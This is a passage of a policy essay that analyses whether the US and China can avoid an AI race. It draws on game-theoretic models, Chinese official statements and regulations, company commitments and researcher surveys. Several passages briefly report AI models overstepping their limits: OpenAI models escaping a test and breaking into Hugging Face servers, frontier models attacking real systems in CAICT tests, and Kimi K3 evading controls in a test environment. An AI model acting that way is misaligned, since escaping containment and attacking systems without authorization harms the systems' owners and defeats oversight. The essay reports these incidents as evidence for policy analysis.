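*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from very similar algebra. It compares the payoff from deploying powerful AI first with the payoff from coming second. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, so its size cancels out of the comparison and doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Countries can therefore end up in a "suicide region", where they deploy an AI that they expect to do them more harm than good, because coming second would be even worse. Tan finds that a larger potential catastrophe widens this region.

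If the runner-up gets nothing, the edges of Tan's suicide region are exactly the two thresholds above. Tan treats this region as a trap, whereas Grace would treat it as an assurance game. They differ because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy even if the other country holds back, while Grace allows that the rival might hold back too.

Tan is right that a country certain its rival will deploy gains nothing by considering the size of the catastrophe. But if it has any doubt, the size matters a great deal, as the fall from 80 to 8 percent shows. Whether Tan's model fits the United States and China therefore depends on whether either government can still change course and convince the other through verification that it has.

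Tan also models a shared prize and finds that the advantage of going first disappears if the runner-up gets half the value. This supports the reasoning behind Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory, but it doesn't support their assumption that two rivals could run one.

### When safety work helps the other side

In the simple games, a country can only build or pass. Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort a developer puts into capabilities relative to its rival, the more likely it is to build AGI first. But each developer also benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. The outcome depends on who wins, whether their AI is safe, and what they would do with it.

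She gives an example that sounds like a strong case for racing. In it, unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 percent chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely than you are to misuse a victory. If you put all your effort into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

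Even so, your best choice in the model is to put everything into safety. That brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more to you than a 50 percent chance of winning with an unsafe AI, because you are better off if the rival wins with some safety than if you win with none.

Much depends on the assumption that half the safety work carries over to the other side. In a dialogue Grace recounts, a friend objects that the other side might not use that work, and might have worse values or make more foolish choices with the power it won. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but she uses them to show that the best speed depends on many uncertain quantities and that intuition is a poor guide to it.

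### What other models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Every team builds AI and chooses only its level of safety, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's chosen level of safety. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

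Their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams with full enmity, if capability varies as much as safety can and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If enmity falls by half, both teams take every precaution. If the teams instead learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead.

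Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal speed and accelerating. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first. Acceleration by either imposes a cost C on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

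(0.5 - x)(A - B) > C,

and an assurance game if C is larger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 percent, for example, the dividing line is a cost of 2.4. Since neither country stops, this is closer to Amodei's idea of pacing than to a halt.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which the countries choose repeatedly. Repetition often helps people cooperate, because each side can punish the other later. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat of punishment weakens if AGI might arrive in the next round. An agreement may therefore be easier to sustain if the countries make it early.

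However, the United States and China are not equally likely to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard that can each race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. By their formulas, in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, two equal countries can sustain a joint pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both raced, it would always prefer to pause if the laggard paused too, but the laggard would join only if catastrophe were at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. This suggests that China, which is currently behind, would be harder to persuade.

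The result may understate how much the leader would give up by stopping. In this model, a country that pauses can still win, so pausing is more like developing AI carefully than stopping.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two companies, which choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, disaster becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further ahead the AI gets. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, the companies can settle into either racing or pacing, which means keeping the most advanced AI level with safety research. At high risk, pacing is stable and racing isn't. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

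Pacing requires the leader to let the follower catch up. If the follower then races on, the leader has given up its advantage and gained nothing. In one example at intermediate risk, a leader with a small head start gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it tries this, against 0.3448 if it races from the beginning. The difference is only 1.5 percent, so a leader can lose little by testing whether its rival will cooperate, though this depends on the numbers chosen. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader won't wait.

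Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, so they can penalize cheating if they notice it quickly.

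### What if the two governments disagree about the danger?

The thresholds assume that both governments assign the same p. Suppose instead that Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent and Beijing puts it at 20 percent, with Grace's original numbers. Beijing will build whatever Washington does, because its estimate is below the 45 percent threshold. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what Beijing believes, it will build too, because its estimate is below 90 percent. One government's optimism is enough to start a race. Raising Beijing's estimate above 45 percent would make mutual restraint possible. Raising Washington's would not stop the race unless it went above 90 percent.

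The countries can also race by mistake. If both put the risk at 60 percent but each thinks the other puts it at 20 percent, both will build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only the US government seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be preparing to race a rival that would have held back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that to cooperate, the countries need a shared assessment of the danger and ways to show each other what they are doing.

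The size of L also affects whether the two governments can agree on restraint. If both considered extinction ten times worse than defeat, 20 and 60 percent would both be above the lower threshold of 8 percent, so they could agree on restraint even if they disagreed about the risk.

Tan shows that a country has an extra reason to go first if it considers itself safer than its rival, and calls this the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. If that loss is 100 and the United States thinks its AI would be 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than China's, the premium is 10, as much as the whole prize. Fear of catastrophe then becomes a reason to race. China may also think its own AI is safer, in which case at least one of the two countries is wrong.

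### Who gets the prize, and how many can build?

The people who decide whether to race may have different incentives from their country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has to think about the next election, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Company executives' interests can differ even more from the public's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company cares about a disaster only because it would end the company's profits, and say that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see delay as a death sentence. The people in charge may therefore have the incentives of an arms race even if their countries are in an assurance game.

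The prize may also be smaller than the arms race story suggests. Chinese developers have recently matched American models within months, and a lead that short may not let either side take everything from the other. If V is 4 instead of 10 in Grace's game, with L still at 10, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 21 percent. But if AI greatly accelerates its own development, a few months could be decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the advantage of breaking an agreement depends on how fast the other side finds out. A country caught quickly may have only about a 50 percent chance of winning the race that follows, while one that hides its cheating for longer could have a much better chance.

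Restraint is usually harder when more teams are building AI. In the 2013 model, when enmity is total and no team knows any team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. It also finds that above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

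Trust also becomes harder to establish as the number of builders grows. Suppose a country must be 80 percent sure that nobody else will build. It needs to be 80 percent sure of a single rival, but about 95 percent sure of each of four rivals who decide independently.

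## What do China's government and AI companies want?

If the United States held back on advanced AI, whether China did the same would depend on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is and how much they expect to gain from it. Outsiders have to infer these beliefs from what officials write, which rules they enforce and what they let companies release.

Some of this evidence deserves more weight than the rest. A government gives up almost nothing by warning about AI, and it may do so to look responsible or to embarrass a rival. A costly signal is an act that requires a party to give something up, so the party would be unlikely to take it unless it meant what it said. For example, if Beijing stopped DeepSeek from releasing a model because the model was too dangerous, Beijing would give up money and prestige, and outsiders could learn a lot from the decision.

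People who favor an agreement tend to start with statements from China about the risks of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists about a dozen. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition" among countries. The memo also cites The Economist's report on a 2024 meeting of the party's Central Committee, which listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety.

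MIRI has a stake in the matter because it wants a treaty against superintelligence. Its memo leaves out Chinese investment in AI and Chinese complaints about export controls. The memo is a useful guide to what Chinese officials have said in favor of cooperation, but it can't show what they would give up to cooperate.

### Official warnings about loss of control

The strongest official language appeared after MIRI compiled its list. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival.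 Qing added that no country could manage such risks alone.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

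The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. But the editors evidently meant to include it, because eleven days later Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word in a shorter article, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

Qing's recommendations are much milder than the warning. Because a broad consensus is unlikely soon, Qing suggests that countries build trust by starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing writes that distrust between the great powers has held back cooperation on controlling military AI and on joint risk assessment. These areas matter most for loss of control, so a government that followed Qing's advice would address the most serious danger last.

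Loss of control can also be a convenient subject for Chinese writers, because the best-known incidents have involved American models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan compared the models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed the incident on America's light regulation, but wrote that refusing to develop AI was by no means the right response.

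Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In October, Hu wrote in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *A Warning About AI That Oversteps Its Bounds* (2026) that CAICT had tried to reproduce the reported incidents and found that, under certain test conditions, some frontier models attacked real systems without authorization. Hu didn't think this proved that AI was generally out of control, but acknowledged that China still needs better ways to evaluate high-risk autonomous abilities, assess models during development and monitor them after release. Officials gain little by publishing their own shortcomings, so this admission is better evidence of concern than another criticism of OpenAI would be.

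### From frameworks to binding rules

The warnings about loss of control have become more specific in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, has published three versions of the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
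| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes part of a governing principle |
| September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, and its speed and direction might exceed human control; an appendix covers the risks of AI agents |

The first two rows are based on Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Reuters also found an expert commentary on the regulator's website that linked the 2025 principle to threats to human survival. The third row comes directly from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

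The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The 2026 version calls innovation and development the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Officials could quote that sentence to argue for either speeding up AI or restraining it.

Officials have acknowledged gaps in enforcement. When TC260 released the new version of the framework, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center told CCTV News that China lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak model safeguards (*What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On*, 2026). Li Yangchun, of a state institute that helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry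 out spot checks.

China's binding rules for AI companies mostly concern content. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer has to register it and pass a security assessment. TC260's 2024 standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Developers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass this test and still be very good at hacking or evading supervision.

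More recent rules also deal with what AI does. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 has a new article on AI safety and development (Weilai Wang, *The Smarter AI Gets, the More Cybersecurity Must Stay "Online"*, 2026). In May, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Reuters, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. As Reuters describes them, the guidelines don't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

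A general AI law could set one. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. In November, the National Development and Reform Commission promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such promises warrant caution because the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

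If Beijing did pass a law that kept dangerous models off the market, it would be much stronger evidence of concern than anything in Qiushi, because Beijing would have to give something up. The content rules suggest it could enforce such a law. They already force companies to test their models, alter them and wait for permission, all of which takes time and money. Beijing has accepted those delays and expenses to control speech, but so far it has shown little sign of accepting similar ones to prevent a catastrophe.

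### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The most detailed account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

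In February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, China launched a network of existing institutions, whereas Britain and the United States had each set up a new government body. The network's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. This arrangement meant the government did not have to choose one of them as its official authority on frontier AI. Tsinghua seems to be at the center, since the network's phone number and address are both there.

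Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among the members. The center sits under the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. It had played only a small part in international AI policy. They suggest it may provide administrative support, or may be there to advocate for development and balance the members who worry about safety.

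CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It doesn't test frontier models itself, but some of its members do. Their tests cover risks ranging from content the government dislikes to help with making dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. CnAISDA can't block a release or require a developer to submit a model. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also lacks these powers, but it does test models itself.

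Its relationship with the Chinese government is also vague. Its leaders say they have official support, and Singer and colleagues believe them. Leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Andrew Yao. Several have warned publicly about catastrophic risk for years.

The motives of CnAISDA's founders may differ from those of the government that backed them. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions it might otherwise have missed. Even so, they consider its creation a victory for the people who had been warning about AI. A small group of scientists became worried in the late 2010s, took part in international meetings and statements, and eventually won an official platform at home, which no treaty required China to create.

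Creating CnAISDA was a weak signal, since it required little of Beijing and put no limits on any company. The association is more important as a channel through which foreign governments can reach Chinese experts who understand the danger and have access to officials.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and create safety teams. Nobody can punish a company for breaking these promises. Almost two years later, Hu was still urging the industry to carry out its safety commitments.

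Zhipu had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside Western companies. Governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish, by February 2025, a plan for handling severe risks. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did several Western companies.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C-plus. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also received Ds, so the Chinese companies were well behind the best American ones but close to the worst. The index gives credit for what companies disclose, so a company that does safety work without publishing it will get a lower grade than it deserves. A foreign government deciding whether to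 trust a Chinese developer would also be unable to take into account safety work it can't see.

Chinese companies may be counting on American companies to solve the hardest safety problems. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said the laboratories think American companies are dealing with the difficult questions of alignment and security, so they can "piggyback on that work". This offers some support for the assumption in Grace's model that one developer's safety work carries over to another. Relying on American companies would be a bad plan if they failed to solve these problems or kept their safety methods secret.

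Company leaders talk increasingly openly about very powerful AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual technology conference in September 2025 that AGI is only a starting point and that artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

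jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet take superintelligence seriously, and suspects that this affects how they think about risk. Wu's speech doesn't fit that description well. But a company can use the word "superintelligence" to impress investors without having thought about whether it could control one, and American companies have done much the same.

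### Reasons to distrust Beijing's safety talk

Chinese officials wrote everything quoted above, but a reader could still think that China would never limit frontier AI. The best evidence for this view is what the government funds and permits.

*Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues, describes how the Chinese state supports every layer of the AI industry, from chips and data centers to research and applications. This support includes a national AI investment fund of about $8.2 billion. That is modest by American standards, given that Alexander expected a single OpenAI model to cost at least $25 billion to train, but the fund is only one source of money. A government that subsidizes every part of an industry is unlikely to welcome a limit on that industry's best products.

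Chinese companies also keep giving their models away. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) lists three releases from the summer of 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. All three companies published the full weights, so they cannot take the models back or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 is the most worrying of the three. Zhou proudly reports that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. That result may overstate its ability, since Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index put it more than six months behind the American leaders. But Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.3, and no Chinese regulator stopped it, whereas American companies restrict access to their most capable hacking models. Restricting the release would have given Beijing an opportunity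 to show that it was willing to make sacrifices to limit dangerous capabilities.

Chinese developers reply that open models help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them. There is some evidence for this. Reuters reported that Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. But open models can still get around controls, as Kimi K3 did in August 2026 in a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

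Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for both safety and security, including the security of the party's rule. JRJ's *China's State Security Minister: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (2026) summarizes an article on AI's dangers that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published on September 13, 2026. Chen put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumors and harmful information cheaply. He also listed cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of society and changes in warfare, but not AI escaping human control.

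The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly concluded in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. But Chen runs an intelligence service, so he could be expected to emphasize spies and subversion. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration had presented a different list. CCTV News's *AI Currently Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026) reports that Wang placed "extreme loss of control" second and cited models that had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. Chinese agencies seem to disagree about which dangers matter most, as American agencies do.

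Both lists included cyberattacks and harm to social order, and both treated foreign restrictions on technology as a danger. Wang's fifth risk was "technological hegemony", including export controls. Chen accused other countries of restricting technology in the name of national security. Qing blamed export controls for damaging the trust that cooperation needs. If chip controls count as a safety problem, China can use any conversation about safety to ask for chips. Americans who suspect that Beijing talks about cooperation mainly to weaken the controls can find plenty of support in these texts.

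Beijing's complaint could be sincere as well as useful in bargaining, since a country that agrees to limits while its rival restricts its access to chips has some reason to feel trapped. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. One way to tell bargaining from concern is to see what Beijing will agree to without getting chips in return. It agreed to an incident channel in September 2026 and to an understanding on military AI in November, while Washington was still withholding Nvidia's best chips. Beijing gave up little in either agreement, so they show only that it doesn't insist on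 relief from export controls before agreeing to anything at all.

Wang also accused foreigners of producing false test reports to smear other countries' models. An agreement on frontier AI would depend on both sides believing the same test results, so this accusation may be a bigger obstacle than the argument over chips.

Beijing also quickly rejected the American proposal for a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, pointed out that Beijing was at the same time warning that AI threatened China's own political, economic and social stability. The two positions are compatible, because Amodei's plan would have tightened the chip controls, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse it whatever it thought about the danger. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a plan that treated the two countries alike.

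### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Many China specialists think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues this in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), where he describes hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies competing to sell products with immediate uses, especially in robotics and manufacturing. A Chinese AI expert told him and others at a meeting in Tokyo that some interest in AGI existed in China but did not drive party policy or the decisions of most investors and local governments.

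Kulacki relies heavily on that one unnamed expert, and a Chinese academic talking to foreigners has reasons to make his country sound unthreatening. But official plans support the same conclusion. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries worth ten times as much. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan set a target for building the world's most powerful model. Chan's study of industrial policy also describes a government that wants AI for its practical uses.

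Sheehan gave Thompson a more careful version of this view. He said Xi believes AI can improve a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders now care about it more than any other technology. Americans tend to treat every new result or accident as a clue about whether AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders don't interpret the same events that way.

Critics think it is a mistake to infer from Beijing's focus on economic growth that China isn't interested in AGI. The Wire China calls this inference a "misconception". A government can want both growth and AGI, and money spent on data centers, chips and engineers helps with both.

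The critics' best textual evidence is in the 2026 Five-Year Plan. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and in 2017 it was reasonable to read it that way. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. The planners therefore seem to mean something more ambitious. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, also thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Thompson cites Chan's own post observing that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

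Qian argues that Chinese scientists who do pursue AGI tend to expect slow progress through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans often expect software to improve itself suddenly. China has a strong robotics industry and too few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse. Each country may have persuaded itself that AGI depends on the strengths it already has. If so, either could misjudge how close the other is to AGI.

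The dispute is partly about whether "China" means its AI companies or its government. There is now strong evidence that company founders want AGI, but weaker evidence that the Communist Party has made it a national goal. Nothing published so far shows a Chinese program to reach superintelligence before the United States. Chinese companies could still race without an order from Beijing, as American companies did for years before Washington took much interest.

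A China that mainly wants useful AI would be easier to coordinate with in some ways, because it would expect a smaller prize from winning. In Grace's game, the smaller the prize, the less a country needs to fear catastrophe before it prefers to hold back. China would also give up less by accepting a ceiling on the largest training runs. But leaders who expect slow progress through factories and robots probably think a sudden loss of control is unlikely, so they may see little point in a ceiling.

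Their estimate isn't fixed. In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future loss of control. By September 2026, it was describing acceleration that had already begun, and officials were citing real escapes from test environments. If Sheehan is right that Chinese leaders haven't settled on a conclusion in advance, more incidents and Chinese institutes' own tests are likely to influence them more than another warning from an American company.

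## What do AI researchers and the public in China and the rest of Asia think?

If China's leaders are still deciding how dangerous AI is, the scientists who advise them could influence what they conclude. Public opinion matters too, because a government will find it harder to limit a technology that people are enthusiastic about. Nearly all the surveys that cover China took place before 2025, so they are out of date. They predate the escape of AI models from test environments in 2026 and a party journal's warning that AI could threaten human survival.

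### When researchers expect AI to outperform people

The most useful comparison between regions comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, conducted in May and June 2016. Grace's team contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Among other things, the team asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.

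Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50 percent chance of such AI within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The figures for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. About 30 percent of respondents had studied in Asia, so a few unusual answers can't explain the difference.

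Grace and colleagues also checked whether seniority, citations, gender or the form of the question could explain the gap. Their estimates imply that, with these held equal, researchers educated in North America expected a wait about 2.9 times as long as those educated in Asia did. The two groups agreed about some jobs. Both thought AI would be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. For retail sales staff, researchers educated in Asia expected about ten years, but those educated in North America expected 20.

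Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers educated in Asia again expected this level of AI significantly sooner than others did in the next two rounds, which drew 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered each participant $50, and 15 percent of those it reached took part. Those who answered the timing question included 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. In that round, those educated in Asia expected such AI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

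The gap shrank less than the fall from 44 years to 11 suggests. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, where forecasts were longest, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions together. Forecasts had also become shorter everywhere. By 2023, researchers as a whole gave a 50 percent chance within 24 years, so a difference of 11 years was still large.

"Asia" here means where respondents took their first degree. A Tsinghua graduate working in California counts as Asian, and many of the 2016 respondents from Asia had moved elsewhere. The regional figures also combine people educated in China, India, Japan, South Korea and other countries. They are therefore better evidence about an international profession than about the laboratories of any one country.

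People who decline to answer may also think differently from those who take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace reports that researchers who had studied in Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to respond in 2023. If the Asian-educated researchers who didn't respond think like those who did, the survey made AI look slightly further away and less dangerous than researchers think it is. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

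### How dangerous researchers think AI is

Some participants in the 2023 survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, first version of the same paper). Others answered a version that mentioned human inability to control AI, or one limited to the next 100 years. Across these questions, the median answer was 10 percent among researchers educated in Asia and 5 percent among those educated in North America or Europe.

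Everyone was also asked to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers educated in Asia were therefore more hopeful about AI overall, but no less likely to think it could end in catastrophe. Their higher answer to the direct questions is weak evidence of a real difference, because the gap disappears in the last row of the table, where the question is nearly the same. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 percent to 10. Answers varied far more between individuals than between regions.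 On the first extinction question, the middle half of all answers covered a range of 19 percentage points.

In the version of Grace's game where extinction is ten times worse than defeat, the threshold for preferring mutual restraint is 8 percent. The median researcher educated in Asia would be just above it, and the median researcher educated in the United States just below. The exact threshold means little, but these answers give no reason to think that researchers from Asia would be harder to persuade of the danger than Americans.

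Researchers who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily want to slow it down. The 2023 survey also asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. This is close to asking about a coordinated slowdown, since no country would gain on another. Across all regions, about 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Many more, 70 percent, wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

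In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking researchers for probabilities gives misleading results because it treats them as able to foresee the future and leaves little room for other concerns. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take their own survey, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of researchers named a threat to humanity's existence. Another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation.

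The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. The AI Impacts questions are better for judging whether researchers dismiss catastrophic risk, and O'Donovan's question for judging which concerns they would raise first with a minister.

Each team has also criticized the other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4 percent, counting only the responses in the final analysis, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent because they count everyone who started the questionnaire. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes more broadly that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field and that rewording a question can change the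 results substantially.

The March 2026 paper by O'Donovan and colleagues adds little about Asia. Roughly 300 respondents worked in China, about 8 percent of those who named a country, and all of them had to answer in English. The paper uses British polls to compare researchers with the public. It found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an even smaller Asian sample. It collected the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk, but only 17 of the 211 whose region it lists were from Asia.

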